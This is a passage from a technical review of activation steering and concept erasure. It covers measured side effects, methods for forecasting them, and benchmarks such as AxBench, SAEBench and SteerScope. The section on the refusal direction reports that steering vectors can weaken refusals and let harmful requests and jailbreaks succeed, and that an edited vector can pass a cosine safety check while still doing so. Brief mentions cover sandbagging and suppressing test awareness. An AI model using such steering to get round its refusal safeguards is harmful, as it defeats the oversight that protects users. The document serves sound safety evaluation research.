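Suppressing features also involves a trade-off between erasing the target and retaining other concepts. Kim and colleagues removed buildings, bears, birds, butterflies and cats one after another. By the end, SAeUron's erasure was near-perfect, but its retention had fallen from 98% to 5%. SAEParate still retained 88%, but erased only 67% of butterflies and 73% of cats. When Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects, SAEmnesia had an erasure rate of 92% and a retention rate of 61%, compared with 64% and 48% for SAeUron.

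### Other image models and language

Nearly all of these scores come from early versions of Stable Diffusion, and the dictionary results depend on a model and classifiers tuned to the same 20 objects and 50 styles. Preliminary tests on newer generators were less encouraging:

| Image model | Method | Target erased (%) | Other objects kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | Ordinary autoencoder | 13.9 | 85.6 |
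| SDXL Turbo | SAEmnesia | 63.6 | 45.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo | SAeUron | 43.3 | 70.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo | SAEParate | 71.7 | 60.3 |

In both models, training with labels improved erasure but reduced retention. The figures are rough because the classifiers were trained on images from a different model.

The original Stable Diffusion encodes the prompt once, and the picture cannot change that encoding. Stable Diffusion 3.5 updates picture and text tokens together, so Kim and colleagues warn that a concept removed from the picture tokens may return through the text tokens. A similar difficulty applies to language models, where later tokens can recover a concept from any earlier token that an edit missed.

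Training features to separate a target from its neighbours has also worked in small language models, where it helped to remove facts about invented authors. But for those authors, as for the objects in UnlearnCanvas, researchers had a complete list of what to forget and what to keep. For gender bias or deception, there is no agreed list of neighbouring concepts to use as labels, and no classifier as dependable as one that distinguishes cats from dogs.

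## Predicting side effects before intervening

Forecasting side effects before any steering could help a developer choose a feature and decide which behaviours to test. Without a list of neighbouring concepts to check, developers would have to steer with every candidate feature on thousands of prompts to see what else changes, which takes a lot of compute.

### Three hundred features in each of four models

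Duan tried to predict side effects in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries and 300 features from each. Duan added each feature's decoder direction, at a strength of 1, to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. The feature was strongly active in some passages and weak or inactive in others. Duan then recorded the changes in the model's output scores and in the features of a second dictionary at a later layer.

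Two measures describe how cleanly a feature steers. *Stability* is high if the feature has a similar effect in every passage. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}_c$ is the change in output scores in passage $c$, and $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{c}\left|\cos(\boldsymbol{\delta}_c,\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}})\right|$$

A signed version leaves out the absolute value, so it also penalises effects that reverse from one passage to another. *Collateral spread* is the number of later features whose activation changes by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of the change in output scores. In GPT-2, features that steered fairly cleanly changed about 12 later features and moved the output scores by about 3.5, which gives a spread of roughly 3.5.

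The spread of an edit counts every later feature that changes, including features for the intended concept. For example, it goes up if steering with a wedding feature activates another wedding feature four layers later. The spread is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the edit's effect is unwanted.

Duan computed the predictors from the dictionary's weights and from ordinary text, without any steering. *Decoder crowding* is the average absolute cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours. Other geometric predictors are the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors and the angle between them. The *direct footprint* is the size of the change in output scores that the decoder direction would cause if later layers did nothing. Duan also counted the other features that tend to be active at the same time.

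A regression trained on four fifths of the features predicted the results for the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for guessing. The combined set leaves out how strongly each feature normally activates.

| Predicted quantity | Predictors | GPT-2 | Pythia | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed stability | Geometry | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
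| Signed stability | Combined | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Later features changed | Geometry | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Later features changed | Combined | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Predictions based only on how often a feature is active never scored above 0.14 on these two quantities, so the dictionary contains useful information about side effects. But the best predictor differed between models. In GPT-2, crowding was the best single predictor and had a rank correlation of 0.466 with the number of later features changed. In Pythia and Llama, the direct footprint predicted that number best (0.391 and 0.464). In Gemma, the strongest single correlation was between the length of the encoder vector and signed stability (0.350).

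Some of this success comes from predicting how strong an effect is, since a stronger effect usually changes more features. Llama's decoder vectors differ in length, so adding one copy of a longer vector is a larger intervention. When Duan divided the number of changed features by the size of the effect, the rank correlation for Llama fell from 0.63 to 0.47 with the combined predictors, and from 0.54 to 0.27 with geometry alone.

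### Choosing features by forecast

In a more practical test, Duan trained the regression to predict a single score that rises with stability and falls with spread, then used it to rank held-out features. The next table compares 25 to 32 features predicted to score well with the same number predicted to score badly, all tested on new passages. The ranking for GPT-2 used geometry alone, and the others used the combined set.

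| Model | Stability, good / bad forecast | Spread, good / bad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its improvement in spread is not statistically significant after the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. Llama's spread fell by about a quarter, the clearest result for a larger model. Gemma's fell by only 4%, and the features with good forecasts had slightly larger effects, which by itself lowers the ratio.

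The benefit also depends on the dictionary. With a Llama dictionary four times as large, the regression still predicted side effects fairly well, but using it to choose features no longer gave significantly better results on either measure.

Even the features whose effects were forecast well had a stability of only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, so their effect in a typical passage was not much like their average effect. Similarly, Hoang and colleagues found that very few features at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B have one shared direction of effect.

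A strength of 1 is also far below the strengths of up to about 50 that Soo and colleagues found Gemma-2-2B could tolerate. In GPT-2, the advantage in spread disappeared by a strength of 2, although the advantage in stability remained. Forecasts that work for small edits may therefore fail for edits large enough to change what the model writes.

### Crowded features need smaller pushes

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that features with close neighbours are easier to steer with, although Duan's results for GPT-2 are a reason to avoid such features. Khan's team chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and amplified each one at increasing strengths. For each feature, they recorded the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate on a set of 100 prompts by at least 10 percentage points. They compared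 this strength with the feature's highest cosine similarity to any other feature, and with its *neighbour density*, the average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours.

Features in denser neighbourhoods usually need less steering strength to reach the threshold. Among features that reached it, the rank correlation between density and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B it was −0.29 at layer 20 and −0.51 at layer 22, but there was no significant relation at layer 24, where steering often made the text incoherent. The relation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B and absent in Qwen3-8B. The geometric measures were also much better at ranking features than at predicting the strength each one needed. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a regression on these measures and joint activation explained less than 7% of the variance in required strength.

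The proposed explanation is that a push along one feature's direction also raises its neighbours, and the neighbours help if they promote refusal too. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of cheap features had an average cosine of 0.129 with a refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of expensive ones. (The refusal direction here was the average of the selected features' own directions.)

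Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work, so their results don't show whether crowded features are riskier. Duan's comparison doesn't settle this either, because it steered every feature at the same strength. A developer would steer each feature only as hard as necessary. Suppose a crowded feature has an average cosine of 0.3 with its neighbours and needs a strength of 2, while an isolated one has an average cosine of 0.1 and needs a strength of 5. By the overlap arithmetic, the neighbours' readings rise by about 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The stronger push also weakens everything else more when the model rescales its activations. A fair test would compare features at strengths that achieve the same intended change, as Khan and colleagues propose in one of their suggested experiments.

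### Sixty-seven behaviours

A change in a later feature matters to users only if it changes what the model writes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on behaviour directly, using 67 behaviours that range from asking clarifying questions to refusing risky requests. They steered with average differences in activations rather than dictionary features. For each vector, they used about 50 pairs of prompts and averaged the difference between the prompt that expressed the behaviour and the one that suppressed it.

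Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with each vector at five strengths, chosen so that the text stayed coherent. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times, for a total of about 128,000 responses per model. Another language model then scored every response for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. To estimate the effect of one behaviour's vector on a second behaviour, they fitted a line to the second behaviour's scores against steering strength and multiplied its slope by the difference between the highest and lowest strengths.

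In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. Of these vectors' effects on other behaviours, 33% to 50% were significant, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering the model to explain its policies clearly also made it volunteer more suggestions. In a small check, a random direction changed the scores by only about 0.007.

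A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in these effects. It ranges from short, punchy answers to elaboration, where the model volunteers suggestions, gives examples and explains background. Overlap between the definitions of the behaviours can't explain much of this pattern, because the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered responses accounted for at most 10% of their variance. The pattern remained when Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for response length.

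Many side effects with different names may therefore be the same change, in which the model says more or less than it normally would. A developer could check for this first, whatever the target. That check alone would not be enough for safety, because 43% to 50% of the significant effects fell mostly outside this pattern. In the two Gemma models, effects on the four core safety behaviours were especially likely to fall outside it.

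The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second language model ranked responses almost identically (rank correlation 0.93), but when one of the researchers rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, only four behaviours met the standard for agreement that the researchers had set.

### Why cosine cannot forecast opposite effects

Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs where both effects were significant, Ong and colleagues found opposite effects like these in 18% to 26% (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). Stricter tests confirmed nearly all of these pairs in the Gemma models and 46 of the 53 in Qwen.

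Cosine similarity cannot correctly predict both side effects when amplifying feature A strengthens feature B but amplifying B weakens A. The cosine is the same in either order, so it gives one prediction for both effects, and that prediction must be wrong for one of them. Any other symmetric measure, such as joint activation, has the same problem.

The two effects need not match. By the first-order formula, the change in B's score depends on the direction to which that score is most sensitive, which can differ from B's steering vector. For example, suppose the steering vectors are $\mathbf{v}_A=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{v}_B=(0.6,0.8)$, with a cosine of 0.6, and the scores are most sensitive along $\mathbf{g}_A=(1,-1)$ and $\mathbf{g}_B=(0.5,0.8)$.

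| Push of 1 along | Change in A's score | Change in B's score |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{v}_A$ | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| $\mathbf{v}_B$ | −0.20 | +0.94 |

Both vectors work as intended on their own behaviour. But steering towards A increases B, while steering towards B reduces A.

Symmetry explains only part of cosine's poor performance. If the two effects in a pair have opposite signs 18% to 26% of the time, an ideal symmetric measure could still predict 87% to 91% of the signs correctly, by getting one right in each of those pairs and both right in the rest. But on behaviours left out of the fit, ordinary cosine explained only 1%, 6% and 19% of the variance in the three models' effects. The best variant for each model, chosen after seeing the results, explained at most 23%. Steering vectors are therefore probably a poor guide to what changes a behaviour's score, even when the two effects have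 the same sign.

### The propagation map

Ong and colleagues' own forecast represents the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour by different vectors, so it can give different answers for the two directions. It takes four steps:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses, with the judge's scores and the model's activations at both the steering layer and a layer four or five blocks later.
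2. For each behaviour $j$, train a linear probe $\mathbf{r}_j$ that predicts its score from the later activations.
3. Fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
4. Forecast the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ as $(W\mathbf{v}_i)\cdot\mathbf{r}_j$.

The matrix $W$, called a propagation map, estimates how later layers change the intervention. Unlike Chalnev and colleagues' linear map, it does not require steered text.

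The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for ordinary cosine similarity. These figures exclude behaviours that the probes could not recognise reliably, which made up about a third of all behaviours in Qwen and up to almost half in Gemma-3-12B.

Ong and colleagues tested the map's forecasts of direction on the 10% of effects with the largest forecasts. The map correctly predicted whether steering would increase or reduce the behaviour in 68%, 78% and 71% of these cases in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

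This is a smaller improvement over cosine than it seems. In the top tenth of pairs flagged by cosine, 66%, 75% and 67% of the predicted directions were right, and the difference from the map was not statistically significant in any model. Perhaps opposite effects are rare among the pairs with the most extreme cosines. The map has a clearer advantage in ranking effects, and it covers more behaviours because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, while cosine needs a working steering vector for both.

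Neither method is good at finding the largest side effects. The 10% of effects that the map flagged as largest included only 18% to 23% of the actual largest 10%. It worked better to simply list the behaviours that changed most, on average, when the model was steered with other vectors. Between 42% and 54% of the top five on this list were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the map's top five. Some behaviours are easily disturbed, whatever the target. A developer who has measured the effects of many vectors could use those records to decide what to test, and use the map to predict the direction of each change.

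The probes seem to cause most of the remaining error. When Ong and colleagues steered the models and applied the same probes to the actual change in activations, the forecasts were hardly better in two of the three models. But when they trained new readouts on the measured effects of other vectors, the rank correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract. Using that information requires steered examples, so the forecast takes more work.

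The formula would accept a feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in place of $\mathbf{v}_i$, but Ong and colleagues didn't test this.

### The dispute over the refusal direction

Safety researchers sometimes check a steering vector's cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction, because they expect a vector that points against that direction to weaken refusals. The best evidence for this check comes from *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026). They computed vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights, and steered six models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each vector, they measured how the success rate of 100 harmful requests changed with steering strength.

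Vectors that pointed more strongly against the refusal direction generally made harmful requests succeed more often. With plain harmful requests, the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on the success rate was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models. When a jailbreak told the model to begin its answer with an agreeable sentence, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models, but the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relation (0.15).

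Ong and colleagues compared the same kind of cosine with each vector's effect on refusal. If the check worked, the correlation would be positive, but it was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in their three models. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals were only 0.06 to 0.19, so chance cannot explain the disagreement with Li and colleagues. The choice of models cannot explain it either, because both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, for which Li and colleagues found some of their strongest correlations.

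The two studies' results most likely differ because they measured different things. Li and colleagues counted how many harmful requests succeeded, while Ong and colleagues used a judge's rating of how strictly the model refuses or hedges, averaged over 96 prompts. Only 16 of these were borderline requests, some of them harmless, and the rest included prompts such as "Book me a flight." So a vector could make a model much more willing to help with a crime and barely change this average.

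The choice of vectors probably matters too. Li and colleagues' nine vectors fell into two groups, one aligned with the refusal direction and the other opposed to it, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. Ong and colleagues tested about 50, many for traits such as using analogies or explaining code. If most of these hardly overlap with refusal, small differences in cosine would be weak predictors of safety.

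The two studies also steered Qwen2.5-7B at different depths: Li and colleagues used layer 19 of 28, and Ong and colleagues used layer 13. Li and colleagues chose their refusal direction from many candidates by testing how well each controlled refusals. Ong and colleagues seem to have used their ordinary steering vector for strict refusal, which may be less closely tied to what causes the model to refuse. Testing Ong and colleagues' vectors on Li and colleagues' harmful requests would help separate these explanations, but neither group has reported doing so.

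A strong correlation between a vector's overlap with the refusal direction and the damage it does would not prove that the overlap causes the damage. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their vectors, the average change in the success rate shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Vectors that point against the refusal direction may also weaken refusals in other ways, so the cosine could predict the damage well even if the overlap caused little of it.

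A strongly negative cosine with the known refusal direction is a good reason to suspect a steering vector, at least for the kinds of traits that Li and colleagues tested, but a cosine near zero is no evidence that the vector is safe. In the worst case for Llama 3.1 8B in the later study by Li and Kasneci, 51.2% of harmful requests succeeded with the original vector, far more than without steering. After the researchers removed the refusal direction from the vector, the figure was 51.4%, even though the edited vector had a cosine of zero with that direction and would have passed a cosine check.

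## Measuring side effects before a safety use

Forecasts miss most of the largest side effects, so anyone who wants to rely on steering for safety still has to steer the model and measure what changes. Existing benchmarks cover some of these measurements but give little information about the concepts closest to the target.

### AxBench and SAEBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared ways of steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope features, 500 for each layer tested. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

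$$O=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

It is zero if any of the three is zero. A relevant, fluent answer that only hints at the concept ($C=1$, $I=F=2$) scores 1.5.

Prompting scored higher than every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. Dictionary features scored lower than simple average differences between examples with and without the concept.

The score covers only two side effects, those on relevance and fluency. If a feature for gender bias also made the model more biased about age, the score would not change. AxBench does contain texts that could be used to test for effects on related concepts. For each concept, a language model finds words with several senses and writes text that uses a sense the concept should not cover. For a concept about river banks, this might be text about savings banks. But Wu and colleagues used these texts only to test concept detection, not steering.

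SAEBench includes three tests of selective removal besides RAVEL. Two come from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024).

The first is *spurious correlation removal*. Researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier also learns to rely on gender. They then zero the features most relevant to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

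$$\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession.

Features that respond to single words can pass this test. In Pythia-70M, a classifier trained on the one-sided biographies was right 63% of the time on balanced ones, compared with 93% for an ideal classifier. Zeroing ten features in a dictionary for the word embeddings, which contain no context yet, raised the accuracy to 85.6%, a score of about 0.75. Words such as "she" and "Mr" reveal a person's gender, but no list of words separates flattery from deserved praise. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary can separate the concepts that matter for safety.

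The second test, *targeted probe perturbation*, uses one classifier for each of several classes. If $D_{ij}$ is the accuracy that the classifier for class $j$ loses when researchers zero the features for class $i$, the score is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,D_{ii}\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,D_{ij}$$

One set of classes is accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and film-makers. Suppose zeroing the attorney features lowers the attorney classifier's accuracy by 30 points, the accountant classifier's by 16 and the others' by nothing. The score averages the damage to the other four classifiers, which is 4 points here. It would also be 4 if each had lost 4 points, so the score does not show that only the accountant classifier was affected.

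Both tests apply classifiers to edited activations, so neither shows what the model would write. Scores from different models are also hard to compare. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B scored higher on targeted probe perturbation than dictionaries trained on the real model. They caution that the classifiers for the random model were less accurate to begin with.

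The third test repeats Farrell and colleagues' unlearning method with 16 combinations of settings. It discards any combination that lowers accuracy on four unrelated subjects to 99% or less, then reports the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology among the rest. Damage to ordinary biology doesn't affect the result.

### A measurement procedure

A fuller test of a steering intervention would have nine steps:

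1. State the intended change in behaviour, and what should stay the same.
2. List neighbours by direction, joint activation, meaning and effect.
3. Add unrelated abilities and safety-critical behaviours.
4. Steer at several strengths, in both directions.
5. Compare methods at strengths that achieve the same intended change.
6. Repeat the tests with random directions and with a prompt.
7. Read what the model writes, as well as its features and multiple-choice answers.
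8. Allow for the number of comparisons, and report neighbours separately.
9. Fix the settings, then repeat the tests on new and unusual inputs.

### Choosing what to test

A feature's label is not enough to define a target, because labels such as "gender bias awareness" can be ambiguous. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues show why the definition should cover every kind of answer. They steered pretrained and fine-tuned models to reduce social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The difference did not show in aggregate scores. They suspect that fine-tuning compresses unrelated behaviours into the same directions.

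Suppose 40% of a model's answers are stereotyped, 40% contradict the stereotype and 20% are unrelated to it. Steering cuts the unrelated answers to 4%, and the other two kinds rise to 48% each. A score that counts only answers contradicting the stereotype would improve by 8 points, even though stereotyped answers also rose by 8 points.

The list of neighbours needs all four criteria because each one misses some side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested how well direction predicts side effects in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj computed steering vectors for seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and a survival instinct, from average differences between examples. Steering with each vector and measuring the other six behaviours, at seven depths in each model, gave 1,176 results. The rank correlation between two vectors' cosine and the effect of one on the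 other's behaviour was 0.29. Ignoring signs, it was 0.04, so the size of the cosine barely predicted the size of the effect.

Before steering a gender-bias feature, a developer might test pronouns because their features have similar decoder directions, and occupations because their features often activate at the same time. The developer would also test bias about age, race and disability, which are similar in meaning. To find the concepts that steering affects most, the developer would need to do a trial run on a small set of prompts and record which features and behaviours change most.

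Unrelated abilities also need separate tests. When Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses within 3 percentage points on each of three benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, school science and everyday situations, accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems still fell by an average of 10.2 points. This figure is imprecise because each test had only 64 problems, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. But it is large enough that a developer who cares about mathematics should test it directly. Safety behaviours such as refusal and honesty also need direct tests, because Siu and colleagues found that they could change while reasoning scores stayed almost the same.

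### Strength, direction and equal efficacy

One strength is not enough, because some side effects appear only above a threshold and Duan's results for GPT-2 changed when the strength doubled.

Testing both directions helps distinguish a link between concepts from general damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that some weak interventions raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU. When they reversed the direction, the gains disappeared or became losses. They conclude that the added concept interacts with the tested ability, though they ran this test on only one benchmark.

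Raj's results for hallucination show the opposite pattern. In the models' free-text answers, the average hallucination score was 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. The part of the effect that reverses with the steering direction is therefore about zero, and the part that stays the same is about 0.22. On these averages, steering seems to have made the answers slightly worse without controlling hallucination.

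Methods also need to be compared at settings where they change the target equally, because a method that barely changes the target will usually have few side effects. Yang and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark, SteerScope, allows this comparison by testing most methods at many strengths. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its eleven side-effect measures cover fluency, relevance, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, jailbreaks and needless refusals. The composite score is the average loss across these measures, with each loss expressed as a share of the measure's range.

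The next table groups methods that added similar amounts of the target concept in Gemma-2-2B. All changes are on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| RePS (vector learned from preferred answers) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| HyperSteer (second network produces the vector) | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
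| S-PSR (learned vector, strength varies by token) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

RePS and the tailored prompt had almost the same efficacy, but RePS reduced relevance more than four times as much. The published comparison omits both methods that use a dictionary feature because they improved the overall AxBench score by less than 0.1.

In both models, all the activation-steering methods that added more of the concept than the tailored prompt also caused more side effects, as measured by the composite score. For example, A-PSR, which applies learned vectors at every layer, raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite losses of 0.11 and 0.12. Steering may still be useful to someone who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can produce.

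The comparison with prompting does not depend much on giving the eleven measures equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and some other method had both higher efficacy and fewer side effects than the tailored prompt in less than 0.2% of cases. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, this rose to 11% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one. A developer worried about only one or two side effects might therefore find a better method than prompting.

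SteerScope applies the same eleven measures to every concept, so it doesn't test for effects on the particular concepts related to each one. It also only tests adding concepts to an answer, not suppressing them. Prompting is a less obvious substitute for steering when an auditor wants to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, because telling the model that it is not being tested may make it more suspicious.

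### Random directions and prompts as controls

Steering a model strongly in almost any direction disturbs it, so a developer needs to know how much of a side effect comes from the chosen direction. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports this well. For each steering strength, it lists the change in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's next-word probabilities, measured by KL divergence, beside the change from a matched random direction.

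| Strength | Steering direction | Random direction | Random as share of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 54% |
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.065 | 56% |
| 30 | 0.170 | 0.095 | 56% |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.181 | 60% |

The random direction caused more than half as much disturbance as the feature's direction at every strength. Much of the disturbance therefore probably has little to do with the concept.

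A single random direction is a poor control because it can have effects of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the score for the target category by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compares dictionary features with 50 random directions at each of three layers. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions had no consistent effect across most kinds of prompt, compared with 21% to 26% of the features. Some of the other random directions gave the text a consistent mood, such as "melancholic".

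Random directions are nearly perpendicular to the target vector, so they may be too easy a comparison. One alternative is to shuffle the labels on the examples used to compute the target vector. But Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that these shuffled vectors often contain part of the target vector. In Qwen3-14B, 25.3% of them had a cosine above 0.5 with it. Every shuffled vector that exceeded the target vector's average effect had a cosine above 0.80. If a shuffled vector has the same side effect as the target vector, the two may be nearly identical, so researchers should report the cosine between them.

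Raj used both kinds of control and added a third, scaling random directions until they disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors moved the target behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all three controls had average effects near zero. These controls can also be used to test side effects. If equally disruptive random directions lower mathematics scores as much as the real vector does, the loss is general damage. A dictionary feature has no labelled examples to shuffle, but researchers can use unrelated features from the same dictionary instead, such as the Japanese-emoticon feature in the sandbagging experiment.

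A prompt that asks for the same behaviour is a different kind of control, used to show which side effects tend to come with the behaviour itself. SteerScope's tailored prompts tell the model to mention the concept even where it doesn't fit, so some loss of relevance is part of the task. Relevance fell by 0.11 with the prompt and by 0.48 with RePS, which suggests that most of RePS's loss came from the method.

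### Reading what the model writes

Multiple-choice tests can miss changes in what a model writes. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B by changing its weights. The model's answers to yes-or-no questions about its values and personality hardly changed, but in free text it wrote more about politics in Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union and was more likely to justify harm or deception. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, which may explain part of the change in topics.

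Pope and colleagues found the change on Belarusian politics, a topic few people would think to test, by having both versions of the model answer the same groups of related prompts. A language model read roughly 20 pairs of answers from each group and proposed a difference between the two versions. A second language model used that description to score new answers without being told which version wrote them. The researchers kept the description only if the scores distinguished the two versions.

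To test the method, researchers secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a particular political view or character trait. In every run, at least one group of prompts about other traits revealed the persona. The method needs only two sets of text, so it should work for steering too. It costs about nine cents per proposed difference. Because it examines typical answers, it could miss rare failures.

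Free-text tests can also show that the intended change is weaker than multiple-choice results suggested. In Raj's tests, steering for and against flattery changed free-text answers in the expected directions, but steering towards refusal did not increase refusal, although the vectors had been chosen for their effect on multiple-choice answers. Steering also stopped Llama 3.1 from finishing some of its answers, which a multiple-choice test could not have revealed.

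### Averages and false alarms

Suppose a developer tests four neighbours of a feature, and their scores change by −0.12, −0.05, 0 and +0.01. The root-mean-square change, which Siu and colleagues use to measure entanglement, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12^2+0.05^2+0^2+0.01^2}{4}}\approx 0.065$$

If the developer adds 46 tests on which nothing changes, the sum of squares stays the same but the divisor becomes 50, so the root mean square falls to 0.018. The average loss falls from 0.04 to 0.003. The steering still harms neighbouring concepts as much as before, so the developer should report them as a separate group and include the largest loss, which is still 0.12.

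A plain average can also hide side effects, because gains and losses cancel. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example from fine-tuning. Researchers trained each model to represent the five groups of people it had represented worst, then checked 58 other groups. The average suggested little harm, but the results by country showed that one model, Bielik, had improved for some groups and worsened for others. Its five worst groups were all American before training and all elderly Chinese afterwards, and the error for one of the Chinese groups had risen by 251%.

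SteerScope's composite score is a plain average of components that don't always rank methods similarly. In the larger Gemma model, methods that did well on most measures did not tend to do well at avoiding needless refusals.

Testing more behaviours produces more false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 50 tests of a harmless intervention would produce 2.5 apparent side effects on average. Pope and colleagues control for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

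$$p_{(k)}\le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}$$

The first $k$ results then count as significant. On average, at most about 5% of them should be false alarms. Corrections can change a conclusion. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the 95% intervals for both steering directions excluded zero at one strength, but the corrected p-values were 0.0549, just short of significance.

For a safety decision, missing a real side effect may be worse than a false alarm. Corrections for multiple comparisons make real effects easier to miss, and a small test can miss them even without a correction. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* reports that MMLU accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% at a strength of 20, which was not significant with 1,000 questions. The drop was about one standard error, so the data are also compatible with a loss of 6 points.

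Raj's rule is better for behaviours that must not get worse. A setting is acceptable only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change stays within the allowed loss on every protected benchmark. Too little data then counts against the intervention instead of in its favour. The rule needs no correction for multiple tests because a setting must pass all of them, so one lucky result cannot get it approved.

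The rule can reject harmless interventions when the limit is strict. Suppose steering changes 5% of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but the interval extends to a loss of about 1.1 points, so the setting fails a 1-point limit. A developer using such a limit needs to test more questions.

### New and unusual inputs

Choosing the best of many settings makes the results look better than they are, so the final test needs new data. Raj chose a layer and strength using one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on another. For some of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, the best choice was not to steer.

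| Allowed loss | Steering settings chosen | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

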